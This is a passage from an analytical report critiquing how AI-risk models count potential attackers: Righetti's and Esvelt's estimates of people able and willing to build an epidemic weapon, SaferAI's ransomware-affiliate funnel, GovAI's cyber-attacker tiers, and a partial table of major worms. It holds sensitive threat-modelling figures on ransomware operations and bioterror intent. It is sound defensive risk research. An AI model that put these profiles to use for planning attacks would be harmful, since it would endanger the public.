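Most of the gap between Esvelt's 30,000 and Righetti's 89,000 comes from people without doctorates. They make up 80% of those who could succeed at both stages in Righetti's point estimates. Their numbers depend on success rates of 1% and 0.05%, for which the evidence is weakest. If both rates were ten times lower, the point estimates would give about 27,000 capable people, most of them PhDs. Righetti also excludes people who lack money or would fail operationally, while Esvelt's calculations exclude neither group. In the 2021 testimony, Esvelt argued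 that an upper-middle-class salary in most developed countries would pay for the facilities.

Esvelt's other statements are less precise. According to a summary of Esvelt's 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, more than 1,000 people could make a virus once scientists have identified it as capable of causing a pandemic. *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024) refers to "thousands of skilled individuals". The 1,000 is a minimum, compatible with 30,000 or even 89,000, so a modeller would be wrong to use it as a central estimate.

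In the full paper, Esvelt also forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they would need to cause a pandemic alone. This is mainly a forecast about access to information, because American biology doctorates have grown by a little over 2% a year, which would add only about a quarter in ten years. In 2021 Esvelt put the number of actors with a credible pandemic weapon at zero, as far as anyone knew, because no one had identified a suitable virus. Righetti instead accounts for this uncertainty in the escalation probability. A modeller who also reduced the count of capable people for this reason would count the uncertainty twice.

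Some virologists consider even Esvelt's figures too high. Angela Rasmussen replied in 2022 that there are thousands of virologists but far fewer have the necessary skills, and said she had spent half her PhD on one such project. If most specialists have similar trouble, 20% is too high for the much broader group of laboratory biology PhDs. At 5%, the bottom of Righetti's interval, 7,500 of the 150,000 PhDs could succeed in the laboratory, which is close to Esvelt's 2021 count of 5,000.

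## Counting criminal groups and states

Nobody keeps a register of criminal hackers comparable to the degree statistics that Righetti could start from. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little about their organisation, costs or campaigns, and that what they do reveal is mostly about successful attacks. Victims often stay silent to protect their reputations. SaferAI therefore estimated the numbers in its scenarios from incident reports, leaks and court cases, while GovAI based those in its computer worm model on a survey.

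### From 700 affiliates to ten groups

SaferAI published its full working for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. An operator writes the software and rents it to affiliates, the individuals or groups who carry out the attacks, and takes about 20% of each ransom. SaferAI counts each affiliate as one actor, whether it is one person or a gang of ten.

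Murray and colleagues estimate that about 80 operators are active, but they count affiliates for only eight. Their guide is LockBit, the most active ransomware service of 2022, which had 193 affiliates at its peak. Because three operators accounted for 53% of attacks in one company's data, they assume that the top three have 150 affiliates each and that five others have 50 each:

3 × 150 + 5 × 50 = 700

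They then remove the affiliates that do not fit the scenario.

| Affiliates that remain | Share kept | Number | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All affiliates of the eight operators | | 700 | LockBit's peak, scaled down |
| Groups of about ten people, at OC3 level | About a third | 200 | Assumption |
| Those that attack firms with 75–250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million | 40% | 80 | 39% of attacked companies had revenue in this range |
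| Those that use double extortion | 40% | 32 | 40.9% of attacks included a second form of extortion |
| Those that enter through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 | 29% of attacks began this way, according to the security company Sophos |

In double extortion, the attackers encrypt the victim's files and also steal copies, which they threaten to publish. The software flaw is in a website or device that anyone can reach over the internet, and it is usually a known flaw that the victim has not yet patched.

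The low and high estimates come from changing the shares:

Low: 700 × 10% × 25% × 20% × 32% ≈ 1

High: 700 × 50% × 50% × 70% × 32% ≈ 40

Murray and colleagues treat 1 and 40 as the ends of a 90% range. The calculations for both ends start from 700 affiliates, which makes the range too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about that number. But each calculation also sets three shares to their extremes at once, which makes the range too wide. If each share independently had a 5% chance of being as low as its low value, all three would be that low in only 1 in 8,000 cases.

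### How often each group attacks

An attempt begins when a group tries to exploit a flaw in a particular victim's system, so scanning the internet for vulnerable systems does not count. Some published statistics define attempts much more loosely. One source that SaferAI found reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or more than 160,000 for each person SaferAI believes works as an affiliate.

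With no direct data on failed attempts, Murray and colleagues made three rough estimates for a ten-person group.

They estimate that the group has time for about 150 attempts a year. They assume that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days, which they round up to five. If six members work on attacks five days a week, the group can make six attempts a week. They halve this to three because members sometimes have to wait for one another and a small group would struggle to manage so many attacks.

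The estimate based on past successes is three or four successful attacks per person per year. If 10% of attempts succeed, each person makes about 35 attempts a year, and the group of ten makes about 350.

The estimate based on income assumes that a group needs one ransom a month to keep its members motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, 3% of attempts bring in money, so a group must make 400 attempts a year to collect 12 ransoms.

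They choose 200 as the most likely value, giving the most weight to working time. The low estimate of 75 is roughly a third of that, to allow for error in the working-time figure. The high estimate of 500 is somewhat above the largest of the three results.

SaferAI's own probabilities for the steps of the attack multiply to a 6.4% chance of success, not 10%. At 6.4%, the estimate from past successes rises to about 550 and the estimate from income rises to 625, both above the top of the range.

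The other problem is that most of the evidence on past successes describes affiliates rather than individual people. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. Data leaked from LockBit in 2025 suggest four or five. SaferAI treats such figures as successes per person and multiplies them by ten for the group. But it also counts about 3,000 people in the 700 affiliates, or a little over four per affiliate. At that ratio, a ten-person group would have about eight successes a year, which would take about 80 attempts at a 10% success rate or 130 at 6.4%. With both corrections, the estimate from past successes is close to the 150 estimated from working time.

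The figures of ten groups and 200 attempts are also the most likely values, not averages. For such quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the ends of the two ranges were absolute limits, the means would be 13.5 groups and 229 attempts, or about 3,100 attempts a year in total, compared with 2,000 from the most likely values. SaferAI's simulations account for the difference between the most likely values and the means, but its simple estimate of $102 million in yearly harm does not.

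### Testing the funnel

Most of the shares in the funnel describe attacks, but SaferAI applies them to groups. If 39% of attacked companies have revenue of $10–50 million, the share of groups that attack such companies could be higher. A group that makes 200 attempts a year probably attacks firms of several sizes and gets in by several routes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which SaferAI cites, found that LockBit's affiliates varied widely in their methods and kept revising them.

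If all 200 ten-person groups instead attacked every kind of target by every method, in proportion to the published shares, each would make 200 × 40% × 40% × 29%, or about nine, attempts a year of the kind in the scenario. The total would be about 1,900 a year, close to the 2,000 from ten groups making 200 attempts each. The mistake therefore has little effect on the estimate of total harm, unless someone multiplies 200 groups by 200 attempts.

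Some conclusions depend on how actors are counted. Arresting one group removes a tenth of the harm if ten specialised groups cause all of it equally, but only a two-hundredth if 200 groups do. An AI system that made software flaws easier to exploit might lead existing gangs to exploit them more often. SaferAI's model could count these gangs as new actors even if nobody new had turned to crime.

Multiplying the shares is correct only if each one holds among the groups that remain after the earlier steps. This is roughly true for the entry method, since software flaws were the way in for 25% of victims with revenue of $10–50 million and 28% of smaller ones. It is less likely to be true for double extortion. Murray and colleagues say that double extortion takes more skill and often several people, so ten-person groups should use it more than the one- and two-person affiliates that the 40% also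 covers. If 70% of the ten-person groups use it, the funnel ends with 16 groups.

The 40% figure is also weak. Three of SaferAI's sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but those cases can include attacks without encryption. A fourth source found that 30% of attacks with encryption also involved data theft. Replacing 40% with 30% would leave seven groups, and replacing it with 93% would leave 22.

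Criminal groups are also changing their methods. The security company Quorum Cyber reports that groups are giving up encryption and relying on data theft alone. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report from Google's incident-response business, describes ransomware operators moving from data theft towards destroying victims' ability to recover. These trends run in opposite directions, but a group that gives up either encryption or data theft no longer fits the double-extortion scenario, even though it is still a criminal group.

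More recent figures for the entry method give a similar or lower count. Mandiant found that exploits were the entry point in 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 and could trace to a starting point. Microsoft (2025) traced 18% of breaches to unpatched web systems. Replacing SaferAI's 29% with Mandiant's share would leave about ten groups, and using Microsoft's would leave about six. Neither figure is specific to ransomware or small firms, and such shares can change quickly. In Mandiant's cases, email phishing fell from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 6% in 2025.

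The starting figure of 700 affiliates appears to be too low. SaferAI cites counts of about 600 to 800 ransomware attacks a month, or 7,200 to 9,600 a year. If each affiliate has three to six victims a year, as SaferAI's other sources suggest, there would be 1,200 to 3,200 affiliates. This range is imprecise because criminals may claim victims they never had, and a few affiliates may be far busier than average. An undercount is unsurprising, though, because the figure of 700 leaves out about 72 of the 80 operators.

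A modeller can also skip the number of groups and apply the shares directly to attacks, since most of the shares describe attacks. Applying 40% × 40% × 29% to 8,400 attacks a year leaves about 390. Ten-person groups make up a little under a third of SaferAI's affiliates and contain about two-thirds of the people in them. If ten-person groups carry out between a third and two-thirds of the attacks, the scenario covers 130 to 260 successful attacks a year. SaferAI's figures give 10 × 200 × 6.4% = 128. That total is plausible but may be low, although the number of groups and the attempts per group are both doubtful.

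SaferAI's own check is less useful for this purpose. It calculates that each person in the ten groups brings in about $210,000 in ransoms a year. For all 3,000 people, that comes to roughly $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. This supports the figures for income per person and the total number of people, but it doesn't test the filters, because the calculation uses only those two figures and would give the same result if the scenario contained one group or 40.

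The ten groups in the final count are 5% of the ten-person groups and less than 2% of all affiliates. The scenario excludes attacks on larger firms, attacks that begin with stolen passwords, extortion based on data theft alone, and everything the 500 smaller affiliates do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they often narrowed a scenario to make its estimates more accurate, and that covering more of the total risk would take many more models. The narrow count is suitable for comparing one type of attack with and without AI, but it is at least 70 times smaller than the number of ransomware gangs in the world.

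### Numbers for each cyber tier

The estimates in GovAI's worm report cover every kind of attacker, from hobbyists to the leading states.

| Tier | Typical members | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
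| TA4 | Some leading cyber states | 10–50 |
| TA5 | The most capable states | About 5 |

Halstead and Righetti call these numbers uncertain because they come from a small survey. Thirteen superforecasters took part in each wave, along with eight cybersecurity experts in the first and four in the second. The researchers recruited experts they could easily reach, and respondents had no chance to discuss their answers and revise them. The ranges are therefore informed guesses about orders of magnitude. Neither these ranges nor SaferAI's funnel is based on an academic census of cybercriminals.

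GovAI's tiers include people who have the ability but never attack anyone, while SaferAI's affiliates are already committing crimes. GovAI's numbers should therefore be larger at the same skill level.

SaferAI's 500 small affiliates would make up between 0.5% and 5% of TA2, so the rest of the tier could include fraudsters, access brokers and hackers who break no laws.

SaferAI's 200 ten-person ransomware groups already exceed the bottom of GovAI's range for TA3, even without counting terrorist organisations, industrial spies or other criminals. If there are actually 1,200 to 3,200 affiliates and the same proportion are ten-person groups, ransomware alone would account for about 340 to 910 such groups. Some of them probably lack the experience or money that RAND's definition requires, but a figure in the upper half of GovAI's range still looks more likely than one near 100.

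The worm model uses the number of actors only to judge willingness, so the width of each range matters more for some tiers than for others. If each actor independently had a 0.1% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one TA3 group is willing would rise from about 10% at the bottom of the range to 63% at the top. Whether there were 500,000 or two million hobbyists would make no practical difference, because at least one would almost certainly be willing. If each TA4 state had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one is willing would be about 10% with ten states and 39% with 50.

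### What threat-intelligence companies count

Threat-intelligence companies investigate attacks and look for signs, such as shared tools or servers, that the same people were behind several of them. Google calls each set of related activity a cluster and gives it a label, often "UNC", for "uncategorised", followed by a number. A cluster can turn out to be a whole criminal organisation, one team within it, or part of a single operation.

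The labels in Mandiant's latest report run as high as UNC6602. If Google assigns the numbers in order, its analysts have opened thousands of clusters over the years, several times GovAI's estimate for TA3, TA4 and TA5 combined. But that total would include groups that have stopped operating and clusters that analysts later merged. The labels also don't indicate skill, so a careless criminal with one phishing page could have the same kind of label as an intelligence agency.

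Google's count of current activity is far smaller. In 2025 it opened records on 83 campaigns, each a set of serious intrusions with a single objective, and on eight wider events in which unrelated attackers used a similar method or flaw. Mandiant's investigators worked on incidents in 35 of the campaigns. The number of groups may differ from the number of campaigns, because one group can run several campaigns and several groups can share one. Google also counts only activity that it can detect and considers significant.

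Counts of ransomware groups differ even for the same year. SaferAI cites one source that found 68 active in 2024 and another that found 95. It also cites the FBI's count of 67 new ransomware variants that year, but a variant is a piece of software, and one group can use several. All three figures cover operators or their software, so they exclude the affiliates who carry out the attacks.

Shares of attacks are also hard to convert into numbers of actors. Microsoft found that more than half of the attacks with a known motive were for money and only 4% were purely for espionage. The ratio of criminal groups to spy agencies may differ from this, because a gang may attack hundreds of firms in a year while a state team may spend that year undetected inside one network.

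### Aliases and splinter groups

Counting the same people under different names makes the total too high. In early 2025, a cluster that Google calls UNC6040 tricked employees over the phone into giving it access to their companies' data. Much later, the victims received extortion notes under the name ShinyHunters. Because of this delay, Google tracks the extortion separately as UNC6240. If the same people did both, one group has three names.

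The opposite error occurs when one name covers many groups. LockBit had 193 affiliates at its peak. A modeller who counted it as one actor but used the number of attempts per affiliate would understate its attacks by a factor of 193.

Splinter groups make counting harder because the number of brands can rise while the number of criminals stays the same. After police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, the number of ransomware groups naming victims rose from 43 to 68, according to one of SaferAI's sources. Quorum Cyber reports that 30% more new groups formed in the year to October 2025, and that some ransomware services now let their customers operate under their own brands. Some of these groups are surely new, but others may be former affiliates under new names.

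SaferAI's method can overcount when a service splits, because it multiplies operators by affiliates per operator. Suppose a service with 150 affiliates breaks into five smaller ones and nobody joins or leaves. A modeller who assigned the usual 50 affiliates to each would count 250 instead of 150.

Many attacks also involve more than one group. Mandiant found that in 10% of the cases it could trace, the attackers came in through access that another group had already gained. A modeller can reasonably count both groups when estimating how many criminals exist, but crediting each with a full attack counts the same victim twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking the models instead, so that the output of the access-broker scenario becomes an input to the ransomware scenario.

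### One state or many teams

Treating each state as a single actor removes most of the aliases at the top of the scale. Mandiant reports that at least ten clusters exploited one flaw in SAP's business software in 2025, four of them probably before SAP issued a fix. Several of the ten were suspected Chinese espionage teams. If, for example, four of the ten were Chinese, a count of clusters would give ten actors, while GovAI's method would give seven, counting China once.

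A modeller who uses the lower number for everyday spying has to assign China the combined attempts of all four teams. Otherwise, the model would leave out three-quarters of their attacks.

The range for TA4 is 10 to 50 states because it is unclear which countries could run an operation with 100 skilled people and $10 million. Aliases hardly affect this range, since the number of countries is well established. A government can buy tools or hire contractors, so a country could enter the tier without training a large force of its own.

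Some state activity resembles that of individuals. In Mandiant's investigations, malicious insiders accounted for 6% of intrusions with a known starting point, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers who had been hired by the companies. Under GovAI's method, they are all part of one TA4 actor. But an employer's security team encounters each worker as a separate job applicant, so a model of insider theft would need to count the workers individually.

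A count of governments also leaves out people who attack on a state's behalf without working for it. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) describes a growing role for politically motivated hackers and "patriotic volunteers" in conflicts such as those between Russia and Ukraine and between India and Pakistan. Most of them would probably belong in the lower ability tiers. But a war can prompt thousands of them to act in the same week, so a model that treats their decisions as independent would underestimate how many attacks happen at once.

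## Estimating how many individuals want to cause mass harm

Almost none of the people who could make and release a dangerous virus would try. The radicalisation rate in Righetti's model is the share of these people who would put at least a month of work into an epidemic weapon in a given year. It excludes people who might tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, or press a button to cause one, but would never do the work.

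The model applies the rate only to people who could succeed both in the laboratory and outside it, because a failed attempt causes no epidemic.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | STEM bachelor's degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicalisation rate per million person-years | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Capable people (product of point estimates) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
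| Expected attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The total is about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti gives a release a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, so the model's baseline risk is 0.15% a year. PhDs are a fifth of the capable people but account for three-quarters of the expected attacks. The interval for everyone else is identical to the one for STEM graduates, although the point estimate is a third as large, so one of the two intervals is probably a mistake.

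If the same rates apply to everyone with the education and money, whether or not they are capable, then 0.045 PhDs, 0.6 STEM graduates and 2 others would start an attempt each year. That is about 80 serious attempts in 30 years, nearly all of them failures. Public records contain only a handful of comparable cases, so either the rates are too high or most attempts leave no public trace.

### Past plots with unconventional weapons

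Righetti estimated the rate in four ways, starting with past plots that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The main public database of such plots comes from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes 593 events from 1990 to 2024 involving violent groups and individuals outside government, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Of those 284, 28 used a biological agent. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, which is a poison produced by a living thing and cannot spread from person to person.

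Righetti took 48 cases of people pursuing biological agents, of which 13 involved something other than a toxin. Assuming that half of the 13 had a STEM degree, and that the world had 21 million such graduates throughout the period, the rate is

(13 × 0.5) ÷ (21 million × 30 years) ≈ 0.01 per million person-years

The assumption about degrees is weak. Righetti could find the education of only about half of these people, and at least half of those had some undergraduate education or more. If everyone with an unknown background lacked a degree, the rate would fall to about 0.005. Binder has the same problem, with no education data for 393 of the 541 individuals in a companion database. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some undergraduate education, but journalists may be more likely to mention a suspect's degree when it is relevant to the crime. Overall, Binder judges that these actors generally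 lack significant chemical or biological skills.

The main text of Righetti's report relies on researcher Rose Hadshar's stricter count of people who would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could. The report gives about two cases in 30 years among STEM graduates and converts this to 0.01 per million. However, 21 million people over 30 years make 630 million person-years, so two cases give a rate of about 0.003 per million person-years.

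Hadshar's longer list, which goes back to 1970, has one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. It consists largely of organisations that the lone-actor model excludes. An older history by W. Seth Carus, which Righetti also used, found 14 cases in the whole twentieth century of terrorists interested in a biological weapon. With so few cases, a decision about one or two can change the rate by half.

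### Comparisons with other rare violence

Righetti also compared epidemic terrorism with violent acts that have a longer record.

| Act | Cases | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicide by airline pilots | 6 since 1970, among about 333,000 pilots | 0.3 |
| Serial killing in the United States | 768 killers at the peak in the 1980s, 117 in the early 2010s | 0.3, falling to 0.05 |
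| Mass shootings in the United States | 845 from 1976 to 2018 | 0.08 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States | 158 of those 845 | 0.015 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.0025 |

Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably at least ten times rarer than pilot suicides, serial killings and mass shootings. Assassination is a closer match because, like epidemic terrorism, it takes planning and has a very specific aim. Allowing for unrecorded attempts, Righetti assumes that people around the world try to cause epidemics about as often as Americans plot to kill their president.

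The main text mistakenly puts that rate at 0.1. An average of 175 million American adults over almost 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, so 32 plots work out to one per 400 million person-years, as Righetti's appendix correctly states. The main text instead uses 32 plots per 400 million person-years, which makes the rate about 30 times too high. At 0.1, attempts to cause an epidemic would be slightly more common than American mass shootings, which contradicts Righetti's judgement.

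### From extreme beliefs to action

A third approach starts with people whose beliefs could justify causing an epidemic and estimates how many would act. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres asked who would cause a global catastrophe if they had the means, and complained that existential risk researchers had hardly discussed the question. Righetti took three kinds of belief from a later paper by Torres: apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity, and forms of radical environmentalism that welcome a smaller population or the collapse of industry.

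No poll measures these groups, so Righetti compared the sizes of their Reddit communities, and how often people search for them, with those of mainstream movements that pollsters do measure. The result is about 330,000 Americans, with a range from 110,000 to 1.1 million. Righetti then gives ranges for the remaining steps, and taking the middle of each reproduces the median:

- Between 2% and 8% accept violence, and this share could be up to four times higher among people with such extreme beliefs. 330,000 × 4% × 2 ≈ 26,000 extremists.
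- Between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 extremists act violently each year. 26,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 0.44 violent acts a year.
- Between 10% and 50% of those acts would be attempts to cause an epidemic. 0.44 × 22% ≈ 0.1 attempts a year.

Among 210 million working-age Americans, this is 0.0005 per million person-years. The mean is higher, about 0.002, because a few simulated worlds contain many more attackers.

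The range for violent action comes from rates in other movements. About 1 in 6,000 American supporters of jihadist violence joined a foreign terrorist group in a given year, while about 1 in 650,000 supporters of far-right political murder killed someone. No data support the final range of 10% to 50%. Righetti treats the result as a lower bound because many attackers have no clear ideology, or adopt one to justify what they already wanted to do. However, online communities attract people who are joking, which inflates the estimate.

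### What forecasters expected

Williams and colleagues also asked their experts and superforecasters what share of people with and without expertise would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. The central answers were about 1 in 100,000 for people with expertise and 1 in 10 million for people without it. Two answers implied a rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if that rate applied only to laboratory biology PhDs, it would mean 150 serious attempts a year.

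At 10 per million, 150,000 PhDs would make 1.5 attempts a year, or 45 in 30 years. If that many scientists had worked on an epidemic weapon, more of them would probably have been discovered. Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question and uses the survey only as an upper bound.

### How the three rates follow

| Method | Rate in Righetti's main text | Rate from the underlying figures |
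|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | 0.01 | 0.002–0.01 |
| Presidential assassination plots | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Extremist beliefs | Above 0.00002–0.01 | 0.0005 (median) |
| Survey, STEM graduates | Below 0.01–100 | 0.1 |
| Survey, laboratory biology PhDs | Below 1–100 | 10 |

Righetti gives no formula for combining these results, but gives the past events more weight than the survey and says that PhDs should have a higher rate than other people. The figure for STEM graduates, 0.03, is about the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. The rate for PhDs is ten times that figure, and the rate for everyone else is a third of it.

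With the assassination figure corrected, the same midpoint would be 0.005, or 0.003 with Hadshar's two cases. The appendix's best guess for an average person is even lower, at 1 in a billion, or 0.001 per million. At that rate, 20 million people would produce one attempt every 50 years, not every 25 years as the appendix states.

If all three rates were ten times lower, the risk of an epidemic would be about 0.015% a year, just below the lower bound of Righetti's interval. The published rates are therefore defensible only if most real attempts are missing from the record.

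### Reasons to expect few attackers

Most terrorists can get what they want more easily with a bomb or a shooting, which takes less skill and brings attention sooner. Few attackers want to kill as many people as possible. Binder found 32 abandoned CBRN plots, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. One British couple, for example, planned a ricin attack and then switched to a bomb.

The same cases also show that intent can be hidden. Binder thinks that many people who carried out conventional attacks may first have considered a CBRN weapon, and the records would list them only as bombers or gunmen. If such people switch to conventional weapons because those are easier, making CBRN weapons easier could keep some of them from switching.

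An infectious disease would also reach the attacker's own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. This risk matters less to someone acting alone, who may have no community to protect. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that lone actors and small independent cells were driven more by narrow personal concerns, and less by collective religious or ethnic causes, than large organisations were. But personal grievances often have a specific target, such as an employer or a former partner, and an epidemic is a poor way to punish one person.

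Caution about untried methods should discourage attempts too. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, and Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors mostly fit their CBRN ambitions to their abilities. Pinson said in a talk, reported in START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, that lone actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". But Righetti points out that al-Qaeda's leaders first doubted the plan to use several aircraft on 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity, then went ahead. An attacker who wants to shock people might also choose a method because nobody has used it.

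### Reasons to expect more than the records show

Followers of some ideologies would favour an epidemic because it kills indiscriminately. Righetti cites online posts, collected by Torres, whose writers say they would welcome new viruses that kill people. Interviewees said that Aum and Ted Kaczynski might have tried to use a virus if they had had access to modern biology.

Little in the CBRN record connects these beliefs with lone attackers. Of the 184 people in Binder's database of individuals who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives, 12 were right-wing extremists and 11 were Islamists. None belonged to a cult or acted for an environmental cause. All 46 cult members in the database were part of formal groups. Kaczynski is not counted because he used bombs. The absence of lone attackers with these beliefs is only weak evidence against a high rate, since people who hold them but never thought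 a biological attack feasible would not be in the database either.

**Ricin and unreported plots.** Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a toxin that would-be poisoners often choose. That is about 0.3 a year. Some experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true number of people with such intent was more than ten a year, over 30 times the public figure. American police forces have no general duty to report ideological plots they stop, and may prefer to keep a case quiet.

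Some of the gap comes from relying on Wikipedia's short public list. START has begun a separate database of criminal cases that its ideological database leaves out. Binder reports 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and the percentages imply that about 20 involved ricin. If 62% of these were American, the same share as for all the events, there were about 12 in ten years, or 1.2 a year, which is four times the rate from Wikipedia. The remaining eightfold gap depends on the experts' private knowledge.

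The number of unknown ricin plots is weak evidence of the number of unknown virus plots, because ricin is far easier to make than a virus and attracts people who want to kill one person. A modeller should therefore not simply multiply the rate for epidemic weapons by 30.

Records can also be wrong in the other direction. *Speaking Truth to Sources* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2022) developed a way to score the reliability of reports because many CBRN incidents in open sources were disputed. Coverage also depends on what governments disclose. Binder's event database has 24 reports from the Chinese authorities, 22 of them about a single group in 1998. The United States accounts for 21% of all events and 35% of the people in the companion database. Binder attributes the 35% mainly to the openness of American courts and the reporting that follows, which could also explain part of the 21%. If the rest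 of the world had as many events per capita as the United States, the database would contain about 3,000 events instead of 593. However, some of that difference may exist because the United States has more such plots per capita.

The definition of an attempt is a better defence of Righetti's rates. Someone who works at home for five weeks and then loses interest counts as an attempt but would rarely appear in any database. Righetti estimates that only 16% of those who work for a month continue for six months. If databases recorded only those people, the true number of attempts would be about six times the recorded number. That would raise the corrected rate of 0.003–0.005 to about 0.02–0.03, close to the published figure for STEM graduates. A factor of six is generous, since police catch some plotters within weeks.

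The model has to count people from the same starting point throughout. Righetti's laboratory success rate already includes people who soon give up. A radicalisation rate that counts only persistent plotters would need to be paired with a higher success rate, or the model would understate the risk.

A widely reported biological attack could inspire several copycat attacks. Terrorism comes in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that some studies have found imitation after news coverage of suicides and mass shootings. But COVID-19 did not seem to make biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, even though it showed the world what a virus can do. Binder also finds that CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and that most surges each came from a single organisation, such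 as Aum in the early 1990s.

Waves make a constant rate misleading even when the average is right. Righetti's figures give an attack probability of about 0.77% in an average year, but nine years at 0.3% followed by one at 5% would have the same average. Long-run expected harm would be about the same, but a government or company would need much stronger precautions in the tenth year.

### Records already reflect the difficulty of attacking

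A low rate of past attempts could mean that few people want to cause mass harm, or that many want to but think they would fail. Ellis (2014), in *Lone Wolf Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argues that lone actors cannot normally get military CBRN weapons and may turn to similar materials in less secure places. Their past choices of weapon therefore partly reflect what they could get.

If the share of the general population that wants to cause mass harm is low because most people know they would fail, a modeller who applies that rate to capable people counts the difficulty twice. The model has already excluded everyone who would fail by counting only capable people.

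Suppose that 200,000 of the world's 20 million STEM graduates could succeed in the laboratory, and that each year 0.1 in every million graduates, capable or not, want to try. The capable ones who want to try all do so, but nine in ten of the others realise they would fail and do nothing. Capable graduates then make 0.02 attempts a year and the others make 0.198, for an overall rate of about 0.011 attempts per million graduates. A modeller who applied this rate to the 200,000 capable graduates would predict 0.0022 attempts a year, about a ninth of the true number.

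Hadshar's count partly avoids this because it is based on judgments about whether each actor would have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been feasible. The resulting rate is closer to the rate among people who could succeed. But these judgments are subjective, and the method can cover only people who did something else violent enough to enter the records.

Capable people may also underestimate themselves. An engineer who could succeed after a year of practice may assume the work is impossible and never start, so the baseline rate should depend on what people believe they can do as well as what they can do. Ackerman and Pinson (2013), in *Gauging the Threat*, thought that the more serious CBRN events might have peaked in the late 1990s, but that easier technology could make lone attackers the biggest threat. A decline in events is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the work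 became easier.

### Whether intent rises with ability

Righetti gives PhDs a rate ten times that of STEM graduates, partly because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to achieve. A person who expects three months of work and a 20% chance of success has more reason to start than one who expects a year of work and a 1% chance. Biologists are also more aware that biological weapons are possible. The usual example is Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 letters.

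The historical record cannot distinguish Righetti's rate for PhDs, 0.3 per million person-years, from one ten times lower. If the world had 150,000 relevant PhDs throughout the past 30 years, they make up 4.5 million person-years. One case in that time would give a rate of 0.22 per million, close to Righetti's. Ivins is a questionable case, because anthrax does not cause epidemics and he was only a suspect. If there were no cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.67 per million at the 95% confidence level.

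The reviewers of Righetti's model disagreed about whether education makes people more or less likely to attack. Four thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and one of them suggested that such people tend to be better off and less drawn to religious extremism. Two argued the opposite. Another reviewer rejected the idea that people without STEM degrees were 30 times less likely to try than PhDs. The median superforecaster gave higher rates than Righetti for all three groups, with a range of 0.01 to 1 per million for STEM graduates.

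Binder's data on successful killers do not suggest that ability and intent go together. Twelve individuals in the database carried out plots that killed five or more people each, with 203 deaths in total. All had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. But they used methods they could carry out, mostly without advanced training, so their cases are weak evidence about who would choose a weapon that requires it.

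The choice strongly affects the baseline. If PhDs had the same rate as STEM graduates, expected attacks would fall from 0.0077 to 0.0024 a year, and the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.05%. STEM graduates would then account for about two-thirds of the expected attacks, instead of a fifth.

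## When criminal groups, terrorist organisations and states would attack

A rate per million person-years suits individuals because there are millions of them and most decide alone. There are far fewer organisations, and more people take part in their decisions. A leader who wants to attack has to persuade members to help and trust them to keep quiet. If the attack goes wrong, the organisation may lose income, allies, a safe place to operate or public support, and its rivals may gain.

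Modellers therefore have to ask what each kind of organisation would gain and lose from a particular attack. Destructive computer worms are a useful test case because individuals, criminal groups and states have all released major ones, and because Halstead and Righetti estimated how willing actors at each of their five levels would be to release one.

### Major worms from 1998 to 2023

Halstead and Righetti took their history from a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. It lists 17 worms that hit a significant number of companies and, according to at least one public source, caused more than $800 million in damage.

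| Likely attacker | Worms | Years | Worms that damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers (TA1 or TA2) | 8, of which 5 are uncertain | 1999–2004 | ILOVEYOU, SirCam |
| Unknown | 4 | 2001–2003 | None |
| Organised non-state groups (TA3) | 3 | 2003–2008 | None |
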